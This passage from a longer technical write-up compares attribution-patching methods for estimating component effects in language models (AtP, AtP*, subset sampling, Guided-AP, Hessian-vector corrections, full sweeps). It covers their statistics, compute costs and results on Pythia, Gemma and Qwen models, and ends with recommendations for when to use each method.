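$$t = \frac{\theta - |\bar i_+ - \bar i_-|}{\sqrt{s_+^2/m_+ + s_-^2/m_-}}.$$

A large $t$ means that the observed difference is too small to be compatible with a true effect of $\theta$.

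Suppose 100,000 nodes remain and the experimenter makes 10,000 runs with $p = 0.01$. Each node then appears in about 100 runs. If the standard deviation of the effects is 0.02, the standard error for a node is about $0.02/\sqrt{100} = 0.002$. For one node, the mean effect is 0.007 in the runs with it and 0.001 in those without, a difference of 0.006. The test requires $t \geq 2.36$ at 99% confidence, so the lowest threshold it rejects is $0.006 + 2.36\times 0.002$, or about 0.011.

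The bound for the whole set is the largest of these individual thresholds. It needs no correction for testing 100,000 hypotheses at once. If some node has a true effect of at least $\theta$, the set can wrongly pass the check only if that node's own test fails, which happens with probability at most 1%.

The large number of nodes still makes the bound looser. Even if all 100,000 true effects were zero, the largest observed difference would be about 4.5 standard errors by chance. The bound would then be about $(4.5+2.4)\times 0.002$, or 0.014. Quadrupling the number of runs would halve the bound.

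Setting aside the top nodes is essential for a useful bound. The numbers above correspond to squared effects that sum to 0.04. If a single node with an effect of 2 stayed in the pool, the sum would be 4.04 and the standard error would be ten times as large. The experimenter would then need about a million runs to get the same bound.

If a high bound comes from one node with an unusually large difference, the next step is to patch that node. In one of Kramár and colleagues' examples, the sampling found the largest missed node fairly early. In another, which had no large missed node, the bound kept falling with more runs.

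Two errors in the paper's appendix and pseudocode need correcting in an implementation. The appendix describes a search for the largest threshold that passes the test, but the bound is the lowest such threshold, as in the main text. The pseudocode for the standard deviation subtracts the squared mean from the sum of squares without first multiplying the squared mean by the number of runs. This makes the standard deviation too large and the bound looser than necessary.

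### When the bound is too low

The t-test assumes that the means are approximately normal and that the effects are not strongly skewed. Kramár and colleagues found that these assumptions tended to hold in their data. They suggest that a bootstrap test, which repeatedly resamples the recorded runs, may be more reliable but needs more compute.

Skew is most likely when a node matters on only a few prompts. In the earlier example, a node has an effect of 1.2 on one pair out of 120, which averages 0.01. If 100 runs include this node, there is a 43% chance that none of them uses that pair. The runs would then show no sign of the effect, and the test could put the node's limit near 0.005, half the true average.

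Interactions can also hide a node's effect. Suppose a node's true effect is 0.03 and its interactions with the other nodes sum to −2. With $p = 0.01$, the average estimate is only 0.01. More runs would reduce the noise in this estimate but not remove the error. The experimenter can test for the problem by repeating the sampling with half the probability. Here the estimate rises to 0.02, and extrapolating linearly to $p=0$ gives the true 0.03. Setting aside the top nodes probably helps too, because they keep their clean values in every run, so their interactions with the remaining nodes never enter the estimates.

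Over several prompt pairs, the bound applies to the size of the average signed effect. A low bound therefore doesn't rule out a node with an effect of +1 on half the pairs and −1 on the other half, because its average effect is zero. Ruling out such nodes requires running the check on separate groups of prompts.

The confidence level also assumes that the experimenter fixes the number of runs in advance. Stopping as soon as the bound looks good makes the true confidence lower than stated.

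### One prompt pair or many

The check takes much less compute per prompt pair when there are many pairs. Suppose again that it takes 10,000 runs in total. With 120 pairs, that is about 83 runs per pair, while verifying the top 1,024 nodes takes 1,024 runs per pair, so the check adds only about 8% to the compute for verification. Differences between the prompts add some noise, so the check may need more runs to reach the same bound, but not 120 times as many.

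With a single pair, all 10,000 runs use it, and the check takes about ten times as much compute as verifying the top 1,024 nodes. The experimenter could instead patch the next 10,000 nodes in the ranking, which would give their exact effects but no information about the 90,000 below them. The choice depends on how far down the ranking a missed node is likely to be.

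## Correcting unmeasured estimates from a few exact measurements

Verification gives an exact effect for each node the experimenter patches and leaves the other estimates unchanged. But each patch also shows how far off that node's estimate was. If other nodes have similar errors, the experimenter can use this to correct estimates they never check. Zhang and colleagues call this method Guided-AP. The single-prompt version estimates one error that many components share on that prompt, while the many-prompt version estimates each component's typical error across prompts for the same task.

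### The single-prompt procedure

Define the error of an estimate as the true effect minus the estimate:

$$e(n) = I(n) - \hat I_{\text{AtP}}(n).$$

A negative error means that the estimate is too high. With a budget of 256 patches for the neurons of one layer, the procedure is:

1. Calculate the AtP estimates and sort the neurons by absolute value.
2. Divide the ranking into eight equal groups and draw eight neurons at random from each.
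3. Patch these 64 neurons, the pilot sample, and calculate the error of each estimate.
4. Take the median of the 64 errors.
5. Spend the other 192 patches on the largest estimates outside the pilot.
6. Use the measured effects for the 256 patched neurons, and add the median error to every other estimate.

In each layer of Gemma-2-9B, the shift corrects the remaining 14,080 estimates.

The procedure uses the median because a few components have very large errors. Suppose the pilot finds errors of −0.03, −0.02, −0.02, −0.01 and +0.20. The median is −0.02, which is close to four of the five errors. The mean is +0.024, which has the wrong sign for those four. The absolute errors total 0.28 with no shift, 0.24 after adding the median and 0.35 after adding the mean. If the experimenter has patched the fifth component, only the other four errors remain, and the median reduces their total from 0.08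 to 0.02, while the mean raises it to 0.18.

Zhang and colleagues compared the median and the mean on identical pilot samples, and the median did better in all nine combinations of model and task. On the name-choosing task with Gemma-2-9B, the median lowered the average error by 17% and the mean by 5%. How they drew the pilot sample mattered less. On Gemma-2-9B, a simple random sample did about as well as one spread evenly over the ranking.

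### When the pilot is worth its patches

The experimenter could have used the 64 pilot patches to verify more of the largest estimates. Zhang and colleagues prove an exact formula for the difference in total error between the two approaches:

$$\text{error removed by using a pilot} = H - E - C.$$

$H$ is the reduction that the best shift would achieve on the unpatched neurons. $E$ is the part of this reduction lost because the pilot only estimates the best shift. $C$ is the extra error that patching more of the neurons with the largest estimates would have removed.

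$H$ is large when most errors share a sign and their median is well away from zero. If the four remaining errors in the example were −0.03, −0.01, +0.01 and +0.03, their median would be zero and no shift could help. The majority sharing a sign doesn't have to be overwhelming. In Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of a layer's errors shared a sign in only 43% to 51% of cases, depending on the task.

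A shift is also the wrong correction for estimates that are too small by a common factor. If AtP estimates every effect at half its true size, the estimates need to be doubled, which raises the positive ones and lowers the negative ones. Underestimation is plausible, since *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* found that AtP underestimated the effects of most layers in the robot model π0.5. Guided-AP could in principle learn a factor instead of a shift, but Zhang and colleagues tested only a shift.

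$E$ depends on how closely the errors cluster. For a pilot of 64, the proof implies that the pilot median lies between the 33rd and 67th percentiles of all the errors with at least 95% probability. If the errors in this range are nearly equal, any value in it makes a good shift. In tests on Gemma-2-9B, the estimated shift achieved 96% to 97% of the reduction from the best possible shift.

$C$ is small when the largest errors belong to the very largest estimates, because both approaches patch those. On subject–verb agreement in Gemma-2-9B, diverting patches to the pilot added error equal to 1.4% of the baseline's error, while the shift removed about 20% of it.

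The pilot can also be too large. For choosing a name, with the total fixed at 256 patches, pilots of 16, 32, 64 and 128 neurons lowered the error by 17.0%, 18.2%, 18.0% and 15.8%. A pilot of 128 gives a slightly better shift but leaves too few patches for the neurons with large estimates.

### Results on MLP neurons

The baseline patches as many of the largest estimates as it can in the same measured time, and leaves the rest uncorrected. Compared with this, Guided-AP lowered the average error per neuron by:

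| Task | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a name | 17.4% | 24.0% | 17.3% |
| Facts | 26.2% | 12.3% | 17.5% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 19.9% | 10.9% | 13.7% |

On Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP did better on at least 96 of the 100 prompts for each task. The evidence for the Qwen models is weaker because each task had fewer prompts, from 10 for choosing a name in Qwen3-32B to 56.

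The errors were already small before correction. On all three Gemma-2-9B tasks, uncorrected AtP's total error was less than 2% of the total effect size, and Guided-AP reduced it to between 0.7% and 1.2%. Many analyses will not need this extra accuracy.

Rounding also matters when the effects are this small. Zhang and colleagues ran the models in 32-bit arithmetic, and when they recalculated the reference effects with the last step of the model in 64-bit arithmetic, the benefit of Guided-AP fell in every setting. It fell from 17% to 10% for choosing a name in Gemma-2-9B, and from 18% to 8% for facts in Qwen3-32B. Using 64-bit values for the experimenter's own patches as well recovered most of the loss, bringing the benefit back to 16% and 14%. So the shared error is real, but rounding makes it harder to measure. One plausible reason is that every measured effect is calculated by subtracting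 the same clean score, so a rounding error in that score shifts all the pilot errors together, and taking a median can't remove it.

A control experiment shows why the pilot has to be representative. Zhang and colleagues used all 256 patches on the neurons with the largest estimates, then shifted the remaining estimates by the median error of those 256. This raised the error in eight of the nine settings, compared with not shifting. In Gemma-2-9B, the error nearly doubled for choosing a name and rose by 80% for subject–verb agreement. It fell only for facts in the same model, by 3%. The neurons with the largest estimates have unusual errors, so experimenters should not reuse their verification results as a pilot.

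The patches are necessary too. Zhang and colleagues also tried subtracting the median from the estimates, which needs no pilot, but this did not reproduce the benefit.

How much time Guided-AP saves depends on the accuracy required. Guided-AP took 2.1 seconds per layer to reach an error of 1% of the total effect size for choosing a name in Gemma-2-9B, while verification alone took 16.4 seconds. For subject–verb agreement, verification alone was faster, taking 0.4 seconds compared with 1.3 for Guided-AP. For facts, Guided-AP with 256 patches did not reach the 1% target.

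A fixed budget of exact measurements also reduces error slightly less as the number of neurons grows. Guided-AP lowered the error on the name-choosing task in Gemma-2-9B by 23% on random subsets of 1,024 neurons per layer, but by 17% on the full layer.

### Learning from earlier prompts

If the estimate for a head has a similar error on most prompts of a task, the experimenter can measure the error on some prompts and use it to correct the estimates on others. There is good evidence that errors recur like this, at least for factual prompts. When Zhang and colleagues split their measurements into two halves, the heads' errors in the two halves correlated at about 0.8 for facts, 0.7 for choosing a name and 0.6 for subject–verb agreement.

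The tests of the many-prompt version covered all attention heads of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 50 prompts per task for calibration and another 100 for evaluation. On each calibration prompt, the 32 heads with the largest estimates were patched, for 1,600 patches per task. The results can help choose which heads to patch on later prompts, or correct the estimate of each head's average effect without any patching on those prompts.

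The typical size of each head's error is enough to choose which heads to patch, but correcting a head's average effect also requires the sign of its errors. Suppose head A's error (exact effect minus estimate) alternates between +0.3 and −0.3 across prompts, and head B's is always +0.1. Head A's average effect needs no correction because its errors cancel, while head B's needs a correction of +0.1. But if we can patch only one head per prompt, we should patch head A, because that removes an error of 0.3 instead of 0.1.

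Guided-AP therefore fits a separate model of error size. Apart from a tiny constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero, it predicts

$$\text{expected size of error} = k_n\,\big|\hat I_{\text{AtP}}(n)\big|^{a},$$

where all heads share the exponent $a$ and each head has its own factor $k_n$. For a head with few measurements, the fit pulls $k_n$ towards the value for heads in general. On a new prompt, the experimenter calculates this prediction for every head and patches those with the highest values. In these tests, the unpatched heads kept their AtP estimates. Zhang and colleagues did not shift them, because the calibration patches covered only large estimates and were not representative.

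To correct an average effect, the experimenter adds the head's mean calibration error to its average AtP estimate. The mean is the right choice here because the target is itself a mean, although the single-prompt version uses the median. Heads without calibration measurements keep their AtP averages. A correction brings the average closer to the truth only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice that error's size.

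### Curvature probes instead of patches

Zhang and colleagues also tried calibrating on the random-sign Hessian-vector products described under second-order corrections, instead of on exact patches. These products estimate each head's own curvature using Hutchinson's diagonal estimator, a standard method for estimating the diagonal of a matrix that is too large to compute in full. Dharangutte and Musco (2022) show in *A Tight Analysis of Hutchinson's Diagonal Estimator* that the expected squared error, summed over the diagonal, is the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries divided by the number of random vectors. Here the off-diagonal entries are the interactions between heads.

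The experiments used eight random vectors on each of the 50 calibration prompts. At the interaction ratio of 77 found for choosing a name in Qwen3-8B, the noise is about 27 times the curvature on one prompt and about four times the curvature after averaging over all 50. The probe results were still stable, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.97 between the two halves of the calibration prompts. The probes may largely measure how strongly each head interacts with the others. That could be useful for choosing heads if heads with strong interactions also tend to have large errors.

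A probe covers every head at once, whereas the exact patches covered only 10% to 28% of heads. But it measures curvature only at the clean activations, so it will miss the error of a strongly saturated head. It also takes more time. On factual prompts in Qwen3-8B, one Hessian-vector product took about as long as 15 patches.

### Choosing which heads to patch

The table shows how the learned choice changed the average error per head, compared with patching the largest AtP estimates. Negative numbers are improvements. Both approaches use the same total time, including calibration, projected over an analysis of 10,000 prompts.

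| Task and model | 16 patches per prompt: exact calibration | 16 patches per prompt: probes | 128 patches per prompt: exact calibration | 128 patches per prompt: probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a name, Qwen3-8B | −12% | −17% | −7% | −19% |
| Choosing a name, Qwen2.5-7B | +29% | +39% | −12% | −15% |
| Facts, Qwen3-8B | +20% | +17% | −2% | −31% |
| Facts, Qwen2.5-7B | +18% | +5% | +2% | −35% |
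| Agreement, Qwen3-8B | −3% | −2% | −4% | −12% |
| Agreement, Qwen2.5-7B | −2% | −1% | −3% | −19% |

With 16 patches, learning made the error clearly worse in three of the six settings. Zhang and colleagues explain the result for facts by noting that the heads with the largest estimates already include those with the largest errors, so a ranking by predicted error can only do worse by replacing some of them. With 128 patches, the probes helped in every setting, and usually much more than exact calibration did. This is possibly because the probes cover a wider range of heads, while calibration patches on the top 32 provide little information about which lower-ranked heads to patch.

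### Correcting average effects

Corrected averages gave both the best and the worst results. The table compares their error with that of uncorrected AtP averages:

| Task and model | Exact calibration | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a name, Qwen3-8B | +5% | −33% |
| Choosing a name, Qwen2.5-7B | +52% | −8% |
| Facts, Qwen3-8B | −75% | −46% |
| Facts, Qwen2.5-7B | −79% | −46% |
| Agreement, Qwen3-8B | −19% | −12% |
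| Agreement, Qwen2.5-7B | −25% | +1% |

On facts, exact calibration removed at least three quarters of the error although it measured fewer than a fifth of the heads. This is possible because a few heads account for most of the error. On subject–verb agreement, the changes were not statistically significant.

Using the 1,600 measurements to estimate the averages directly gave 5.8 to 14.9 times as much error as using them to correct AtP, and was worse than not patching at all. AtP estimates exist for every evaluation prompt, so the correction only has to account for their errors.

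Statisticians call this kind of correction a difference estimator. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) uses it to combine many machine-learning predictions with a few exact measurements, and derives valid confidence intervals for the result. The basic method assumes that the measured cases come from the same distribution as the rest. Guided-AP's calibration breaks this assumption because it patches a head only on prompts where the head's estimate is large.

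This can make the correction increase the error. Suppose a head's estimate is large on one prompt in ten, where it is 0.20 too low, and is 0.01 too high on the other nine. On average, it is 0.011 too low. Calibration uses only the first type of prompt, so it adds 0.20 to the head's estimate on every prompt, and the average becomes 0.189 too high. Zhang and colleagues consider the 52% increase for Qwen2.5-7B consistent with this kind of bias. The probes, which cover every head on every calibration prompt, lowered the error in the same setting.

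An experimenter who wants corrected averages could avoid the bias by choosing a set of heads first and then patching them on randomly chosen prompts. For example, 1,600 patches would cover 160 heads with ten prompts each. Zhang and colleagues did not test this design.

### How long an analysis has to be

Calibration takes a fixed amount of time, which matters less the more prompts the analysis covers. Suppose it takes 400 seconds and one patch takes 0.009 seconds. For 100 prompts, that time is enough to run about 440 extra patches per prompt, which would cover more than a third of the heads in Qwen3-8B. For 10,000 prompts, it is enough for only about four extra patches per prompt.

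In the experiments, the projected break-even points were:

| Use of calibration | Prompts needed to break even, where it helps |
|---|---|
| Choosing heads, 16 patches per prompt | 1,900 to 24,000 |
| Choosing heads, 128 patches per prompt | 900 to 15,500 |
| Correcting average effects | about 500 to 2,700 |

The ranges cover both exact calibration and probes. They are all projections from measured compute and errors, since the evaluation used 100 prompts. At 100 prompts, patching the largest estimates was better in every setting, for both uses.

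Few of the analyses described so far use enough prompts. Kramár and colleagues used at most 120 prompt pairs, and Zhang and Wang used 35 to 280 prompts per task. Generated prompts allow larger analyses. *MIB* (2025), which introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, provides 10,000 training examples for the task of choosing a name. But exact calibration did not improve the average effects on that task in either model.

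The break-even points depend heavily on the setup. Zhang and colleagues report that full calibration took 384 to 1,050 seconds, including loading the model. The 1,600 patches took only 14 seconds on factual prompts in Qwen3-8B, so someone who already has the model loaded could break even sooner.

### Little benefit for finding the top ten

Lowering the average error did not reliably improve recovery of the ten nodes with the largest effects. In the single-prompt tests, verification alone found nearly all of them, so the shift could recover almost no more. The shift mainly improves the estimates for thousands of neurons with small effects.

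In the many-prompt tests, lowering the error sometimes made recovery of the top ten worse. In one name-choosing setting with Qwen3-8B, the probes lowered the error by 11%, but the share of the top ten found fell from 99.2% to 97.0%. With 16 patches per prompt, that share fell by 3 to 7 percentage points in some name-choosing settings. One likely reason is that patches chosen by predicted error can leave out heads near the top-ten cutoff, where even a small error changes the list. Correcting the average effects did not reliably improve recovery of the top ten either.

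An experimenter who only wants to find the most important nodes should therefore spend the whole budget on patching the nodes with the largest estimates. Guided-AP is worth considering when the analysis uses the effect sizes of nodes that the experimenter won't patch.

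## Comparing cost and accuracy to choose a correction

Plain AtP takes two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair. The table shows what each other method adds in a model with $L$ layers:

| Method | Extra forward passes | Extra backward passes | Nodes covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| QK fix | none, but attention computations worth less than 2 | 0 | all queries and keys |
| GradDrop | 0 | $L$, or $(L-1)/2$ with reuse of intermediate results | all |
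| GIM or RelP | 0 | 0 | all |
| One shared Hessian-vector product (HVP) | 0 | 1 | all, with interactions mixed in |
| HVP in $K$ steps | $K$ | $2K$ | one |
| Midpoint gradient | 1 | 1 | one |
| Integrated gradients with $S$ points | $S$ | $S$ | one |
| Activation patching | 1 | 0 | one |
| Subset sampling with $M$ runs | $M$ | 0 | all nodes in the pool |
| Guided-AP with $B$ patches | $B$ | 0 | $B$ exactly, the rest by a shared shift |

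Activation patching takes the least compute of the methods that treat one node at a time, and it is the only exact one. The shared HVP takes longer than you would expect from a single extra pass. On Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang measured 0.8 seconds per prompt for AtP on all components and 2.2 seconds with the HVP correction.

### A budget for one short prompt

The prompt about Michael and Jessica in the bar, which Kramár and colleagues used to test attention nodes, has 15 tokens, including one that marks the start of the text. Pythia-12B has 36 layers with 40 heads each, and each head has four nodes at every token, so there are 86,400 attention nodes. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, the costs are:

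| Step | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Plain AtP | 4 |
| QK fix | less than 2 |
| GradDrop | 72, or 35 with reuse |
| Verifying 100 nodes | 100 |
| Patching every node | 86,400 |

The figure of 35 leaves out the backward pass that plain AtP already runs. Including it, the backward passes cost 37.

AtP with both corrections and 100 verified nodes takes about 178 forward passes, roughly one five-hundredth of the full sweep. GradDrop uses most of the compute for the estimates, and the same compute could patch 72 more nodes. GradDrop is therefore worth using here only if it lifts an important node from below rank 172 into the top 100. With reuse, the threshold is rank 135.

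The full sweep can also skip the first ten token positions. The noise prompt first differs at the 11th token, where it has "Ashley" instead of "Michael". Activations at a token depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the first ten positions have identical activations on both prompts, and patching them changes nothing. This leaves 28,800 nodes at the remaining five positions.

Zhang and colleagues ran 1,600 patches on attention heads of Qwen3-8B in 14 seconds on an H100, a data-centre GPU. At that speed, 28,800 patches take about four minutes, and perhaps six in a 12-billion-parameter model. Someone studying only this prompt pair could run every patch and not worry about saturation or cancellation.

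The approximation becomes useful when there are more nodes or more prompts. A sweep over the full set of 120 prompt pairs takes 3.5 million patches. Pythia-12B has 20,480 neurons in each layer, so patching the neurons at the same five positions takes 3.7 million patches for a single pair. Either job would take more than eight hours at the speed measured on Qwen3-8B. Longer prompts increase both the number of nodes and the time per patch.

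### The Pythia experiments

The main evidence on both corrections still comes from the 2024 experiments of Kramár and colleagues. They compared methods on four Pythia models, with 410 million, 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 12 billion parameters. Each model had six tests, three on attention nodes and three on neurons:

| Prompts | Attention nodes | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| One focused pair | Michael and Jessica | Barcelona and Beijing |
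| One random pair | Two unrelated passages | The same two passages |
| A set of pairs | 120 pairs built from six names | 100 pairs on choosing "a" or "an" |

The two random passages, one about a festival and the other about rules and regulations, come from The Pile, a large collection of text. Kramár and colleagues selected passages that the smallest model could predict well, so they are not entirely random. The "a" or "an" prompts begin with one example of each article because small models did badly without these examples.

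Each test measured the compute needed to find and verify all of the top $K$ nodes, for a range of $K$. AtP performed well throughout, and the QK fix improved it further on attention nodes, on single pairs and on the set of 120 pairs. The fix makes up for its added compute once it saves two patches.

GradDrop reduced the number of false negatives on single pairs, but its cost was a disadvantage when the aim was to find only a few nodes. The effect of this cost is easiest to see if both methods rank the nodes perfectly. For Pythia-12B, the total costs are then:

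| Nodes to find | AtP with QK fix | AtP\* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 79 |
| 10 | 16 | 88 |
| 100 | 106 | 178 |
| 1,000 | 1,006 | 1,078 |

Searching for one node takes 11 times as much compute with GradDrop, but searching for a thousand takes only 7% more. This is why AtP\* looked worse on the summary score. On the set of names, averaging over prompts reduces the benefit of GradDrop, so the extra compute was even harder to justify.

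Kramár and colleagues repeated the comparison on the two focused pairs in Pythia-12B with a target of 90% of the top $K$ nodes instead of all of them. They found that AtP\* ranked most of the important nodes high, and that the few remaining false negatives accounted for much of the verification needed to find every node. An experimenter who can accept missing one important node in ten therefore needs much less verification and has less reason to use GradDrop.

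AtP and AtP\* were only somewhat less effective on the random pair, even though patching there changes far more than one name or city. Kramár and colleagues treat this as tentative evidence that the method does not depend on a carefully matched noise prompt.

The choice of metric also made little difference. On the name prompts, AtP\* ranked nodes about equally well with three metrics. Zhang and Wang found a similar result for the size of AtP's errors. They patched 128 neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, before the activation function. AtP's error was 33% for the raw score of the right answer, 39% for the logit difference and 41% for the log probability, with overlapping confidence intervals.

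The direction of patching mattered more, since AtP\* did notably worse under denoising (patching clean activations into the noise run). This result is unexplained, so a researcher who uses denoising should check the ranking against a sample of real patches rather than assume that the other results carry over.

All of these results are for Pythia models and mostly for short prompts with a clear right answer. Kramár and colleagues think the results will probably transfer to other families of language model, but they did not test any.

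### The comparison on Gemma-2-9B neurons

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a comparison that includes AtP\*, second-order corrections and exhaustive patching on the same neurons. They used 30 prompts for each of three tasks and measured three layers of Gemma-2-9B, with 14,336 neurons each. The table gives the total error as a percentage of the total effect size, followed by the time per layer in seconds.

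| Method | Choosing a name | Facts | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain AtP | 1.474% (0.3 s) | 1.828% (0.3 s) | 1.404% (0.3 s) |
| Verification in order of AtP | 1.292% (2.6 s) | 1.725% (1.3 s) | 0.909% (1.7 s) |
| Verification in order of AtP\* | 1.286% (3.5 s) | 1.721% (2.7 s) | 0.898% (2.6 s) |
| One HVP step | 1.321% (18.7 s) | 1.758% (18.7 s) | 1.029% (18.8 s) |
| Four HVP steps | 1.314% (131.5 s) | 1.757% (131.6 s) | 0.930% (132.0 s) |
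| Integrated gradients, four points | 1.313% (73.8 s) | 1.757% (73.3 s) | 0.924% (73.3 s) |
| Guided-AP | 0.952% (2.7 s) | 1.230% (1.3 s) | 0.723% (1.6 s) |
| Patching every neuron | 0% (125.2 s) | 0% (53.4 s) | 0% (69.2 s) |

The AtP\* ranking barely improved on the plain one and took 0.9 to 1.4 seconds longer per layer. Even this small improvement may come from patching more neurons rather than from a better ranking. The AtP\* version patched 256 neurons, while the plain version patched slightly fewer, as many as it could in the time Guided-AP took. In their larger set of prompts for subject–verb agreement, Zhang and colleagues found that this shortfall accounted for about 1% of the plain version's error, compared with an AtP\* advantage of 1.2% on that task.

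This result is evidence only about GradDrop, because neurons have no queries or keys for the QK fix to correct. It is no reason to leave out the QK fix when patching attention nodes.

It is also a limited test of GradDrop. GradDrop is meant to find a few important neurons that plain AtP misses, but the measure adds up the errors of all 14,336 neurons. Verifying neurons in the order plain AtP ranked them already found nearly all of the ten largest effects in this model, so GradDrop had little left to find. The extra compute may also matter less in a wider analysis, since one set of GradDrop passes ranks the neurons in all 42 layers. Still, GradDrop had almost no benefit even on single prompt pairs, where it should help most.

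The second-order corrections did worse. On 256 neurons, four HVP steps took longer than the full sweep on every task, and integrated gradients took longer on two of the three. Doubling the integrated gradients points to eight left the error unchanged to three decimal places, so correcting these 256 neurons more accurately would not have helped. Nearly all of the remaining error was in the other 14,080 neurons.

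Counting passes underestimates how slow HVPs are compared with patching. By that count, an HVP step should take about as long as five patches, but in these measurements each of the four steps took as long as 15 to 34 patches, depending on the task. A GPU can process many patched runs in one batch, which probably explains much of the difference. Experimenters choosing between the methods should therefore time both on their own hardware.

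### When to patch everything

Patching every node is best when it takes only minutes, because it leaves no false negatives and needs no verification. The total time is roughly the number of nodes whose activations differ between the two prompts in a pair, times the number of prompt pairs, times the measured time per patch.

This favours a full sweep for whole attention heads, even in fairly large models. Zhang and Wang recommend one-step HVP for models with at least 8 billion parameters because integrated gradients would take too long. They report that one-step HVP took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours on their larger models. But Llama-3.1-8B has only 1,024 heads, so patching all of them on 55 prompts takes about 56,000 forward passes. This would take about eight minutes at the speed Zhang and colleagues measured on Qwen3-8B, and it would give exact effects.

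The same is true of whole MLP layers. In the example with Michael and Ashley, Pythia-12B has 180 MLP outputs that could have an effect, one for each layer at each of five positions. A sweep takes about as much compute as AtP\* with 100 verified nodes.

A sweep can also be the best choice when accuracy requirements are high. In all nine model and task combinations that Zhang and colleagues tested on neurons, plain AtP with at most 16 patches per layer kept the total error below 2% of the total effect size. Getting the error below 0.5% by verification took 1,936 to 15,920 patches per layer, or 11% to 72% of the neurons. Near the upper end of this range, it makes sense to patch the remaining neurons too.

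Even patching every neuron is feasible for a single prompt. At the measured times per layer, it would take between 37 and 88 minutes across the 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B, but a hundred prompts would take days.

### Recommendations by case

When a full sweep takes too long, the choice depends mainly on the type of node and the number of prompt pairs:

| Nodes | One prompt pair | Many prompt pairs |
|---|---|---|
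| Queries, keys, values and head outputs | QK fix; add GradDrop for a long list | QK fix |
| MLP neurons, patched after the activation function | Plain AtP; add GradDrop for a long list | Plain AtP |
| MLP outputs and residual-stream vectors | RelP | RelP |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Plain AtP | Plain AtP |
| Edges | QK fix and MLP fix | QK fix and MLP fix |

The first two rows mostly follow the advice of Kramár and colleagues, who recommend AtP\* for single prompt pairs but don't limit it to cases where the experimenter needs a long list of nodes. That limit seems sensible given how much compute GradDrop takes and the later results on Gemma-2-9B. If the experimenter wants the 20 most important nodes, the compute is probably better used for verification. GradDrop makes more sense for someone who wants hundreds of nodes and needs the list to be nearly complete.

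RelP takes no more passes than AtP, and it estimated the effects of patching MLP outputs and the residual stream much better in most of the models that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested. Its estimates were still poor in Qwen2-7B, so verifying them is particularly important in larger models.

Most sparse autoencoder features are inactive on any given token, so a sweep is more practical than one would expect from the total number of features. Kramár and colleagues cite autoencoders with 10 to 20 active features for every 500 neurons. Zhang and Wang tested about 2,500 features at each of two layers in GPT-2 Small and found that plain AtP's estimates correlated with the measured effects at more than 0.999. One HVP correction removed over 80% of the remaining error, but it could hardly improve the ranking because the correlation was already so high.

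For edges, the recommendation remains untested.

The purpose of the analysis can change these choices. To rank nodes, the experimenter should verify the top ones and use their measured effects. For estimating the sizes of effects that are too numerous to measure, Guided-AP is the best-supported option, at least for neurons, and GradDrop scores are unsuitable.

When looking for a circuit, a set of components that together produce the behaviour, the effects of individual components may be the wrong thing to measure. GIM, which Edin and colleagues designed for joint effects, is a better choice for this purpose than plain attribution patching on edges, but its scores are not a substitute for single-node estimates.

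Model size affects the choice less than one might expect, because a larger model slows both estimates and patches. But GradDrop needs more forward passes in deeper models, adding 48 in Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, and 72 in Pythia-12B. Small models also have fewer nodes. On the same name prompt, Pythia-410M has 7,680 attention nodes that could matter, about a quarter as many as Pythia-12B, and each patch is much faster. A full sweep is usually the better choice for a model of that size.

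### Signs of a wrong choice

If a ranking has many values and head outputs near the top but hardly any queries or keys, saturation may have caused AtP to underestimate the queries and keys. The ranking can also be correct, for example when the two prompts give a head the same query. Applying the QK fix takes little compute and helps tell these cases apart. If some queries or keys rise hundreds of places with the fix, plain AtP was underestimating them, and the experimenter should confirm this by running actual activation patching on a few. The experimenter should also patch any node that has a small estimate but a large change in attention.

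An experimenter can test whether GradDrop is worth using on a few prompt pairs by ranking the nodes with and without it, then patching those that rank near the top only with GradDrop. If their measured effects are small, GradDrop is adding false positives and the experimenter can skip it for the remaining pairs.

Running real patches on nodes lower down the ranking can reveal a widespread failure. Suppose the experimenter has verified the top 100 of the 28,800 nodes and then patches 300 random nodes from the rest. If none has a large effect, they can be 95% confident that at most 1% of the remaining nodes have one. That could still be 287 nodes, so a small sample cannot show that the list is complete. Subset sampling gives a stronger check on the remaining nodes.

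The verified nodes can also be used to test the estimates. If many estimates have the wrong sign or bear little relation to the measured effects, the ranking below those nodes is probably unreliable too. Checking each layer separately helps because poor estimates in one layer can distort an otherwise good ranking. Zhang and Wang estimated how quickly the second derivative changes along a patch, which determines the error left after one HVP step. In GPT-2 Small, the typical value was several hundred times larger in the first layer than in the last. Gemma-2-2B showed no such trend, so the layers with poor estimates may differ between models. If only one layer has poor estimates, patching it directly may be simpler than changing the method.

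The choice of replacement activations can also cause large errors. For attention heads in Gemma-2-2B, Zhang and Wang found a median AtP error of 7% when the noise prompt was the clean prompt with one random token changed. The error was 16% with activations from a different prompt and 18% with zeros. Using a noise prompt closer to the clean one may therefore improve the estimates more than a correction would. But it also changes what is measured, because the effects then reflect only the remaining difference between the prompts.

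With second-order corrections, a large gap between the one-step and two-step estimates is a sign that the patch is too large for one step, as it was on the name task in Pythia-410M. The experimenter should then run activation patching on the affected heads instead of adding steps.
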